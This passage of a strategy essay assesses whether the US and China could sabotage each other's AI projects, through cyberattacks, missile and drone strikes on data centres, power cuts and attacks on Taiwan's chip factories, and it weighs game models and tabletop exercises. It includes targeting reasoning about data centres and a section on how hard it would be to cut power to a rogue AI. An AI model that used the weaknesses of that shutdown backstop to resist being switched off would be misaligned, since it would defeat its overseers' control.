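The clearest evidence that China prepares for sabotage comes from intrusions into American public services. In February 2024 the NSA, CISA and FBI warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying.

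The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the Volt Typhoon intrusions at a meeting in Geneva. The Americans present took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan. China publicly denies responsibility, and its cybersecurity agencies have accused the United States of inventing the story.

Volt Typhoon shows that Chinese hackers can get into important American networks and stay there for years. The 2024 warning did not describe an attack on an AI laboratory or data centre, or a shutdown of any of the services. Access to an electricity company's network might be useful against an AI project that relied on the company, but the hackers could lose that access before they needed it. In December 2023 the FBI removed malicious software from hundreds of American routers that the group was using to hide its activity.

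The United States has a force for such operations, Cyber Command. Its 2018 strategy called for constant activity against rivals in cyberspace, including disrupting attacks at their source. A defence law passed that year treats secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity. It also allows the president and defence secretary to order Cyber Command to respond to a continuing campaign of cyberattacks by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. That provision is a poor fit for a preventive attack on an AI project that looks peaceful, although a president might rely on other powers.

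Most of Cyber Command's operations are secret. Around the 2018 midterm elections, it reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda, briefly disrupting the company's work. This is evidence that Cyber Command can cause short disruptions, but much weaker evidence that it could keep a heavily defended AI project from operating for months.

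China also accuses American agencies of preparing sabotage. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry said the hackers had first stolen data from employees' phones and later tried to reach the timing system. Banks, power companies and communications networks depend on accurate time, so an attack on the center could disrupt them. Like Volt Typhoon, the alleged operation gained access but caused no known breakdown.

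The closest case to AI is a series of attacks on DeepSeek's online service in January 2025. The company temporarily limited new registrations, but there is no sign that the attacks interrupted the training of its models. Chinese state media reported that the attacks came from American internet addresses, but an address does not show who controlled the computer or whether a government was responsible.

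Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a cyber command would need little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centres, because preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is part of its job. That seems likely, and such plans would be secret. But no public evidence shows that either government has prepared or carried out sabotage meant to stop the other's AI development.

### How AI changes attack and defence

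A hacker has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it and then explore the victim's network without attracting attention. AI can speed up all this work and run many attempts at once, which could shorten the preparation. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and a government with a few months' warning of a recursion would need to work much faster.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

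This is better evidence about ordinary attackers than about the best state hackers, whose work the centre may not have seen. Still, it suggests that AI had so far done more to make access easier than to create attacks that defenders could not stop. The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). Such campaigns could give saboteurs more routes to the services that data centres depend on.

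Defenders can use AI to search their own software for weaknesses and to watch for unusual activity. They benefit only if they fix what they find, and fixes can be slow in power and cooling systems that have to keep running. Leading AI laboratories have an advantage in defence because they can use their own unreleased models. A Chinese hacker who attacked an American laboratory might face defences built with a better model than any available in China.

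That advantage could grow during a recursion. If AI systems improved every few weeks, they could also improve the laboratory's security, and the rival's tools would soon be out of date. A rival that expected this would want to plant its malicious code early, before it knew whether a recursion would happen. The laboratory's new defences might then find the code before the rival used it.

### How much delay would be enough?

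A delay that barely mattered to Iran's nuclear programme could matter a great deal in AI. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so a cyberattack that delayed an American project by six months might let China catch up. The United States would then lose its chance of dominance even though its project survived.

Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead and each successful attack delays it by one month. China needs six successes to close the gap. If each attack has an independent 70% chance of success, all six will succeed only about 12% of the time. If each attack instead went unnoticed and ruined a three-month training run, two would be enough, and at the same odds both would succeed 49% of the time. These numbers are invented, and 70% may be too high for later attacks because the laboratory would learn from earlier ones.

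The calculation also assumes that nobody sabotages China in return. If each side delayed the other by six months, the American lead would be unchanged. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis described, sabotage likewise slowed both sides but never halted AI development.

Scholars of cyber conflict have a more general reason for doubt. Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen reviews, argues that speed, intensity and control work against one another in cyber operations. A fast, powerful attack, for example, is likely to be hard to control. Stuxnet took a long time to prepare and did limited damage, but it still spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Natanz. MAIM would need attacks that were fast and powerful but also controlled enough not to start a war.

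Jason Healey replies that states have mostly been unwilling to attempt higher-stakes operations, and that the effects of repeated operations can add up. A government that feared permanent domination might well commit more people and accept more risk than the creators of Stuxnet did. Past operations therefore can't prove that a determined attempt to stop an AI project would fail. But a rival deciding whether to race has little reason to expect such an attempt to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that states could improve their ability to maim AI projects by cyberattack.

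Both governments have hackers who can get into important networks, and the United States has used its own to cause real disruption. Neither has publicly shown that it can keep a large AI project from recovering after a cyberattack. Fear of such an attack might make a laboratory spend more on security or expect delays, but on the public evidence it is a weak reason to give up a bid for superintelligence. A government that wanted to be surer of stopping a rival's bid would have to consider physical force.

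## Can they disable them by force?

A state has already attacked data centres from the air, though not to stop an AI project. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran retaliated against American bases and civilian sites across the Gulf. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, nobody had used physical weapons before against the public cloud, the rented computers on which many companies and governments run their software.

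### The attacks on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, physically separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that if one fails the others can keep running. The UAE region lost two of its three zones and the Bahrain region lost one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Payments companies, several large banks and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service, reported disruptions. The UAE's third zone kept working, but some of its services were disrupted because they relied on the damaged zones, according to an AWS notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*.

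Amazon took months to find out how bad the damage was. On the first day, it expected to reconnect one of the UAE zones within hours of getting permission to restore power, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By the end of April, it expected repairs to take several months, Arab News reported in *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In September, it told customers that it could not recover anything they had stored only in that zone or only in Bahrain, according to the announcement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). It still had no date for restoring full service.

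The March drones may not have caused all of this loss. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) reports that Iranian state media claimed in July that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site, which Amazon had stopped using in early April. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), Amazon said only that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and was worse than its services were designed to withstand.

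Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its buildings. Careem moved to other regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. By September, most customers were running elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, the attackers chose the Bahrain site to identify its role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities". The American military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, but it is not known whether the attacks affected any of this. RUSI's analysts think Iran very probably didn't know what the sites were doing for the military. They suspect that it wanted to make the war more expensive for the United States and its Gulf partners,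 and to disrupt daily life. Iran's explanation also doesn't fit the damage well, because Bahrain was the only one of the three sites that did not take a direct hit on 1 March.

About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets, according to *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a huge AI complex under construction near Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed that the map was accurate, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

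The attacks are good evidence that a small number of drones can put a large data centre out of action for months, and that a state at war will treat such buildings as targets. They are much weaker evidence about the United States and China. Iran was already under heavy bombardment when it struck, so it was not starting a war. It is a regional power, and its targets were Amazon data centres in small countries just across the Gulf. No one has reported that the attacks stopped anyone from developing AI. American and Chinese data centres are mostly at home, which should protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks, according to the Modern War Institute article.

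### Can owners protect their data centres?

Most data centres have fences, cameras and guards to keep out intruders, but nothing to stop a missile. Their cooling units, generators and gas turbines stand in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, thinks an attacker could shut down a data centre by destroying some of its cooling units, without hitting the computers.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that data centres on the surface cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course in flight. They think a developer could put its chips underground, but construction would take three to five times as long. If a large surface site takes 18 months to build, an underground one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. If the record for computing power at one site kept doubling every seven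 months, the computing power of the largest surface sites would grow more than 30-fold in the three years that building underground would add at a minimum.

The UAE has decided that some protection is worth having anyway. It originally planned a single 26-square-kilometre campus that would draw 5 gigawatts. Since the attacks, officials have been planning to spread most of it over several sites, according to Reuters' sources in the Straits Times report. They have considered building some of it underground and putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains. The new design also includes interceptors and electronic jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and spare power and cooling systems. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says only that work is going ahead as planned and the details are under review.

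These measures are cheaper than burying everything, and they don't have to stop every missile to be useful. If interceptors shoot down half the missiles, the attacker needs twice as many. If the owner has spare cooling units, the attacker has to destroy those too. Even buried chips have to release their heat, so an attacker could hit the cooling equipment on the surface. The chips would survive, though, and the owner could get them working again by replacing pumps and fans.

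*Superintelligence Strategy* is probably right that neither country could protect its leading AI sites from a determined military attack in the next few years. But that doesn't mean the other country has enough suitable weapons to destroy them.

### Three campuses or hundreds of targets?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If they are right, the threat of a physical attack is credible only if the attacker is prepared to start a nuclear war over AI.

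The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. The computing power of a single leading project is quite concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly half as many as all of China had at the end of 2025. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) puts the expected cost of that campus at well over $40 billion. Destroying it would badly damage one developer's plans.

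A country's total computing power is much more spread out. The table compares individual sites with rough national totals based on Epoch AI's estimates. The totals are older than the figures for the sites, so each site's true share is probably smaller.

| What the attacker destroys | H100-equivalents lost | Share of the country's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, the largest American site | 1.5 million | At most about 14% |
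| The three largest American sites | 3.3 million | At most about 31% |
| Horinger, a large Chinese site | 81,000 | About 5% |

Destroying the three largest American sites would leave at least two-thirds of the country's AI computing power. Even destroying all 99 sites worldwide in Epoch AI's database would leave about half of the world's AI computing power. Chinese computing power may be still more scattered. A report by the private intelligence company Strider and the technology-policy group SCSP (2025) cites a Chinese institute's count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024, though some may be small or unfinished.

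The number of weapons needed grows quickly with the number of campuses. As a hypothetical example, suppose each campus has eight large buildings, the attacker wants to hit each building twice, and half its missiles get through. It needs 32 missiles for one campus, 96 for three, and 3,200 for a hundred. It might need fewer if it aimed only at the cooling equipment, or more if it wanted to be sure of lasting damage.

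China would have trouble delivering even 96 conventional missiles to the middle of the United States. Memphis, where Colossus 2 stands, is about 10,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China. The few weapons that can fly that far are mainly intercontinental missiles, which normally carry nuclear warheads. Still, American planners no longer assume the country is out of reach. The Marathon Initiative (2023), a think tank, considers Chinese strikes on the American homeland, including conventional ones, an especially worrying threat. It quotes the 2018 National Defense Strategy's statement that the homeland is "no longer a sanctuary".

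A state can also launch weapons from inside its enemy's territory. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia on trucks and used them to damage bombers at airfields thousands of kilometres from the front. Small drones carry too little explosive to demolish a data centre, but they might wreck exposed cooling units at several sites at once. The RAND argument gives too little weight to attacks like this. But such an operation would take a long time to prepare and would be hard to repeat once the victim knew what to look for.

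The United States is better placed than China to use conventional force. It has stealth bombers and submarines that can launch cruise missiles, and RAND has studied how American long-range conventional strikes in a war over Taiwan might lead China to use nuclear weapons first. Some people in Washington have already suggested attacking Chinese data centres, according to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). But the United States would have to hit more sites than China would, because no single Chinese site matters as much as the largest American ones. China would have only a few huge targets, but it has few conventional ways of reaching them.

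RAND's argument is therefore convincing for an attack meant to end a rival's AI industry, but less so for an attack on one project that depends on a handful of known campuses. Both countries could probably damage a few such sites without nuclear weapons, although China would find it much harder. Whether this would stop the project depends on how easily the rival could move the work to its remaining computers.

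### Cutting the power

An attacker might try to cut the power to data centres instead of blowing them up. A single substation or power line can serve a huge campus, and disabling it could take far fewer weapons than destroying the buildings.

The best recent evidence comes from research on a different problem, whether American officials could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. It also identifies backup power as a physical obstacle, since data centres kept running on their own supplies when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The paper treats a grid cut-off as at best a weak backstop.

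A foreign attacker could ignore American court orders, but it would still face the backup generators. It could wait for the diesel to run out, although the owner could bring in more by truck. It could bomb the generators, but then it would have to hit every campus and would lose most of the advantage of attacking the grid. Unlike a blackout, the Gulf strikes also led to the loss of backup power at one of the UAE data centres. Objects hit the site and started a fire, and firefighters cut off the generators as well as the main supply.

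Some new campuses will hardly use the grid. The risk-analysis company Occam Edge tracks 12 projects that plan to generate most of their power on site, with an announced capacity of 10.6 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). An attack on the public grid would do little to these projects, but their own turbines and gas pipelines would become targets. When an off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July, it ran on diesel, though a longer failure would have been a harder test.

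Cutting power to a data center campus could interrupt a project, possibly for months if the attacker destroyed large transformers or other equipment that is slow to replace, but it would leave the chips intact. If the campus shared its supply with a city, the attack would also black out homes and hospitals, making it look much less like a limited strike on AI.

### Chip factories in Taiwan

Rebuilding destroyed data centres requires new chips, and most of the world's most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan. The leading manufacturer, TSMC, makes Nvidia's best AI chips there, including those smuggled into China. Moving production elsewhere is slow. The Hoover Institution lists the limited number of leading chip factories and advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, among the main limits on AI's growth. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced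 lithography machines.

Taiwan is therefore a weak point for both countries, but more so for the United States. American developers get most of their best new chips from the island. China depends on Taiwan less than it once did, because American export controls have cut off much of the supply and pushed Chinese developers towards chips made at home. The Taiwanese factories are also within easy range of Chinese missiles, so if China wanted to slow American AI by force, it could strike them far more easily than targets in Texas.

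Like an embargo, an attack on the factories would leave American companies with the chips they already had, so it would come too late to stop a project that was months from superintelligence. It would help China mainly in later years, when American companies could not add chips or replace worn-out ones.

Destroying Taiwan's chip factories as well as the data centres would set developers back much further, because they could rebuild the data centres but might have no chips to put in them. But such an attack would mean a war over Taiwan as well as AI. It would also stop production of chips for phones, cars and machinery around the world, including many that Chinese companies use. That loss would hurt the attacker whether or not the attack prevented superintelligence. China might accept the loss if it was already fighting for the island. The United States could hardly use the same threat against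 China, since it would have to bomb a partner it has long helped to defend, and its own companies would lose the most.

### How long would the damage last?

Amazon's customers could carry on if they had copies elsewhere, and an AI developer can copy its weights and training code just as easily. After an attack, the developer would still have most of its engineers and everything they had learned. It would mainly lack computing power, which it could look for in its other data centres.

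Moving a bank's software is much easier than moving a large training run, which needs tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. A recursion might be easier to move than a training run because it consists of many separate experiments. Colgan and colleagues note that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so more sites can do it and those sites are harder to spot. The government could also order cloud companies to reassign chips from customers to the project. That would be expensive and unpopular, but a government that thought it was in a race for superintelligence might do it.

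An example with invented numbers shows the value of this spare capacity. Suppose a developer has ten equal sites and its project needs six more months on all of them, or 60 site-months of computing. If the work can be divided evenly among the remaining sites, the project takes 60/n months with n sites left. The last column assumes that the developer can take over five more sites after the attack.

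| Sites destroyed | Delay with no spare capacity | Delay with five extra sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1.5 months | None |
| 5 of 10 | 6 months | None |
| 8 of 10 | 24 months | 2.6 months |
| 10 of 10 | Until the developer rebuilds | 6 months |

Without spare capacity, most of the delay comes from destroying the last few sites. An attacker that misses two out of ten has not stopped the project, but may believe it has if it does not know about those two. With five extra sites, destroying all ten original sites delays the project by only six months. Real work divides less neatly, so the actual delays would be longer, but spare sites would still reduce them.

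How quickly the target can rebuild also limits the delay. Construction of the first phase of Stargate UAE began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to start working in 2026. That phase will eventually draw a gigawatt and cost $30 billion. A rich country in a hurry could therefore replace a medium-sized site in perhaps a year, if it could get the chips. This is also why Frelinger and Mueller want American AI to be resilient enough to withstand an attack, and why Mazarr recommends dispersing and duplicating it.

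Dispersing a training run over distant sites also slows communication between the chips, and each site needs its own power, cooling and guards. Hendrycks and Khoja count this kind of expense as a benefit of the threat.

A delay of a year could still decide a race in which China is only months behind. Physical destruction should also delay a developer for longer than the cyberattacks that either country is known to have carried out, because the developer has to replace equipment worth billions of dollars. But most figures on delay are for a single attack. If the owner rebuilds, the attacker can strike again, as Iran did in Bahrain in July. A state willing to keep attacking could hold back a rival's largest projects for years, but it would have to fight a long war against a nuclear power.

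## Would leaders carry out the threat?

A government that could wreck a rival's data centres might still prefer living with the rival's AI to risking a war over it. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, expect rivals to meet any aggressive bid for AI dominance with sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places that view at one extreme of published opinion on how likely preventive conflict over AI is, and the work of Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the other.

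### What makes a preventive attack more likely

States sometimes fight because they expect to be weaker later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines whether AGI could tempt them to do so. Its framework has four factors, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from RAND's version of the study. The last column of the table below applies them to the United States and China.

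| Factor | What makes an attack more likely | The case of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | It will be large, fast and lasting | Depends on whether AGI brings decisive weapons and explosive growth |
| How well force would work | The rival relies on a few vulnerable sites | A few campuses are huge, but developers can move some of the work |
| What force would cost | The attacker can avoid a wider war | Hacking is fairly cheap, while missile strikes could be ruinous |
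| Whether conflict seems inevitable | The rival will attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | Depends on how each government reads the other's intentions |

An attack is most likely if leaders expect all the changes in the top row and think that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead. It is less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind will think it has time to catch up.

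Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the country that is behind to attack the leader. A state that already has AGI might have better weapons, and so a better chance of winning with few losses. If China expected a United States with AGI to sabotage Chinese AI, China would have a reason to hurry, which is the opposite of what MAIM is supposed to achieve.

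The two camps are partly discussing different events. Burdette and Demelash write about AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a recursion that leads to something far more capable. Burdette and Demelash accept that leaders might gamble on war if they expected a decisive and irreversible loss of power and thought they could prevent that loss without a general war. The main disagreement is therefore about whether leaders will come to hold both beliefs.

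Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that people who convince government officials that AI will transform the world may also make an attack more likely. MAIM has the same problem, because a government that comes to believe in superintelligence may attack rather than only threaten to.

### How much would China have to fear?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. To disarm a nuclear power, a state would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at once, with a plan it could never fully test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and isolate its command systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that even a country with AGI and a vastly better arms industry could not safely invade a nuclear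 power, and could coerce it only to a limited extent. If Chinese leaders agree, they have less to fear from American AI and less reason to attack it.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a conventional war easily, because the enemy adapts and great powers are hard to defeat decisively.

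China may also find it easier to steal AGI research than to attack it. Karl Mueller, whose chapter appears in the same collection as Fearon's, thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use. In that case an attack would damage the research they hoped to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. It advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets there first, so either country could turn to theft instead of attack.

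Stealing an AI model is less useful to a country that lacks the chips to run it. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. The strongest motive to attack may therefore belong to a third country with no leading AI project to lose, although most discussion of MAIM treats the standoff as a contest between two countries.

American promises would only partly calm such fears. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why a rival might doubt these promises. First, a promise made today has to hold when the United States is far more powerful, and a consequence that would restrain it now, such as a damaged reputation, might then seem trivial. Second, leaders and their ambitions change. Pointing out that private companies build American AI would not help much either. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo,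 which beat the best human players of the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

A rival might hold back from attacking even without complete reassurance. Patell and Guest point out that it may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If a Chinese leader thought each step had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about one in eight. That risk is alarming, but it is a much weaker reason to order an attack than near-certainty would be.

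### Domination later or war now

A state that threatens to attack can itself be deterred from attacking. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a severe non-nuclear attack, including one on civilian infrastructure. The Biden administration's 2022 review no longer listed such targets, but it still gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences. A cyberattack that ruined one training run would hardly qualify, but an attack that blacked out several states to stop a data centre might. Chinese leaders would have to guess which attacks risked a nuclear response, so the vagueness meant to help MAIM's red lines would also protect the American project they wanted to attack.

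China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. An American president who wanted to bomb data centres in mainland China could not be sure China would keep this promise, and China could also retaliate with conventional weapons against American bases or data centres.

Delaney adds that China's willingness to attack depends on what it expects the United States to do next. If the United States had publicly committed to severe retaliation, China might never attack. American leaders might also dismiss a sincere Chinese threat, because China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action. Attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already at war over Taiwan.

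A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how a leader's beliefs could decide the matter. Let r be the chance that the rival's project succeeds if left alone, d the chance that success leads to domination, s the chance that an attack stops the project, and w the chance that the attack leads to a major war. If the leader thinks war and domination are equally bad, and ignores smaller costs, attacking is worthwhile only when

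r × d × s > w.

| Leader and attack | r | d | s | r × d × s | w | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful leader, missile strike | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 7.5% | 20% | Wait |
| Frightened leader, missile strike | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 43% | 20% | Attack |
| Frightened leader, strike that probably fails | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14% | 20% | Wait |
| Frightened leader, strike that probably means war | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 43% | 50% | Wait |
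| Frightened leader, cyberattack | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7% | 2% | Attack |

Whether a frightened leader attacks also depends on the attack's risks and its chance of success. The leader holds back from missile strikes that are unlikely to work or likely to start a war, but orders a cyberattack that will probably fail, because it risks so little. Mueller likewise argues that defences that will probably stop an attack do not discourage it if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. Attackers can also hope that nobody will trace a cyberattack or a quiet act of sabotage to them, which makes retaliation less of a worry.

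Leaders would therefore probably carry out the mildest part of the threat, but it is much less clear that they would order the attacks most likely to stop a project.

### What the game models assume

Two RAND studies treat the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

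Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race between two identical countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country chooses, at the same time as the other, whether to develop AGI at a baseline speed or to accelerate by taking resources away from reducing risks. Exactly one of them builds AGI. The winner receives a payoff A, and the other receives B, its benefit from using the technology once it spreads.

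Suppose A is 100 and B is 20. Countries that choose the same speed have equal chances of winning, but a country that accelerates alone wins 80% of the time. If the winner accelerated, both countries also suffer damage from the riskier AGI.

| Choices | Payoffs if the damage is 20 | Payoffs if the damage is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 68 for that country, 20 for the other | 36 for that country, −12 for the other |
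| Both accelerate | 40 each | 0 each |

If the damage is 20, each country gains by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 40 instead of 60. If the damage is 60, each would want to accelerate if it expected the other to, but not otherwise. This matches the report's main finding. Countries race when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

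The countries in this model cannot sabotage each other, so it can explain why they might race but not whether one would attack. The model also assumes that somebody will certainly build AGI, which rules out the outcome a saboteur hopes for, that nobody builds it.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game in which sabotage is an option. In the basic game, each country chooses once. Cooperation would give them the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Root then adds the possibility of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

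Whether the basic result supports the claim that rivals will attack depends heavily on how much a country would expect to lose by sabotaging its rival. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each country gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 12 and its victim 2. Sabotage then gains a country 2 points whatever the other does. If war would lose it 1,000 points, sabotage becomes the worse choice once the chance that it leads to war exceeds 1 in 500. Mutual sabotage can be the outcome of such a game only if the gain from sabotage is larger than the expected loss, including the risk of war. The model cannot settle whether the gain is larger, which is the question in dispute, because the answer is one of its assumptions.

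Mutual sabotage also differs from the outcome MAIM is supposed to produce, in which fear of sabotage prevents a bid for AI dominance. That fear cannot deter anyone in a game played only once, because neither country can respond to what the other does. Repeated rounds normally make cooperation easier, since a player who cheats in one round can be punished in a later one. In Root's model they make matters worse, which should worry anyone who expects the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

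Root's last extension is more hopeful. It adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse of AI or loss of control, which could lead the countries to cooperate on preventing AI's spread. Shared danger had no such effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where waiting did not make catastrophe less likely. In these models, whether fear of AI restrains countries depends largely on whether restraint makes them safer.

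### What players do in exercises

People in tabletop exercises have chosen to attack fairly often. The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies that want to develop radically transformative AI. A game typically has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

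Companies usually supported their own governments. Cyber operations were widespread, mainly for spying, and the theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players sometimes fought earlier too, mostly over Taiwan, which could disrupt the supply of chips. These disruptions slowed AI development but did not stop it, and they made the situation less stable.

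Sabotage also slowed both sides but stopped neither in the smaller set of games that Abecassis described. These results moderately support the claim that rivals will attack, but they count against the claim that the prospect of attack will deter a race. The losing players in Intelligence Rising used force because the winners had kept going.

The Intelligence Rising findings come from an independent specialist's structured interviews with the game's three main facilitators. They rely on the facilitators' memories and don't measure how often players attacked. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules create something like a race from the start. Later players knew more about AI safety than earlier ones. People who volunteer to play for an afternoon are unlikely to think about AI as a president or a general secretary would, and they know that nobody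 will die if they order a missile strike.

The facilitators noticed another weakness of role-playing. American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders deserve even less trust than their portrayals of American presidents.

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise asked participants how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that the advice depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, though not necessarily an attack. Such a response would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This fits Burdette and Demelash's emphasis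 on beliefs. It also suggests a practical obstacle, since a government may still be debating what AGI is when the time to act runs out.

CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such an exercise could show which agencies would object, what evidence they would demand and how long a decision would take, but it would be less useful for predicting what a president would decide.

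### Does an unclear threshold reward striking early?

The moment when AI becomes powerful enough for one country to dominate others may be obvious only in hindsight. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that this gives rivals a reason to act before anyone reaches that point, perhaps even with nuclear weapons.

Uncertainty is not always a reason to act quickly, though. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's project is a bid for dominance. If it is and the government does nothing, the bid will succeed and do the government 100 units of harm, as much as a major war would. An attack has a 60% chance of stopping the project and a 20% chance of starting a war.

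If the government attacks at once, its expected loss is 40, half from the chance that a real bid survives and half from the risk of war. If it never attacks, its expected loss is 50. If its spies could find out within a month whether the bid is real, it could wait and attack only a real one. Its expected loss would then be 30, plus 20 times the chance that a real bid gets beyond reach during that month, so a 10% chance would bring it to 32. Attacking at once is better only if that chance is above 50%, or if another month of spying would reveal nothing.

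Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in their chapters of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the danger comes mainly from a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it makes developers cut corners and because a state that believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. In the example, waiting is more useful when the race is open and more dangerous when it is fast, so a fast, secret race would be worse than either a slow one or an open one.

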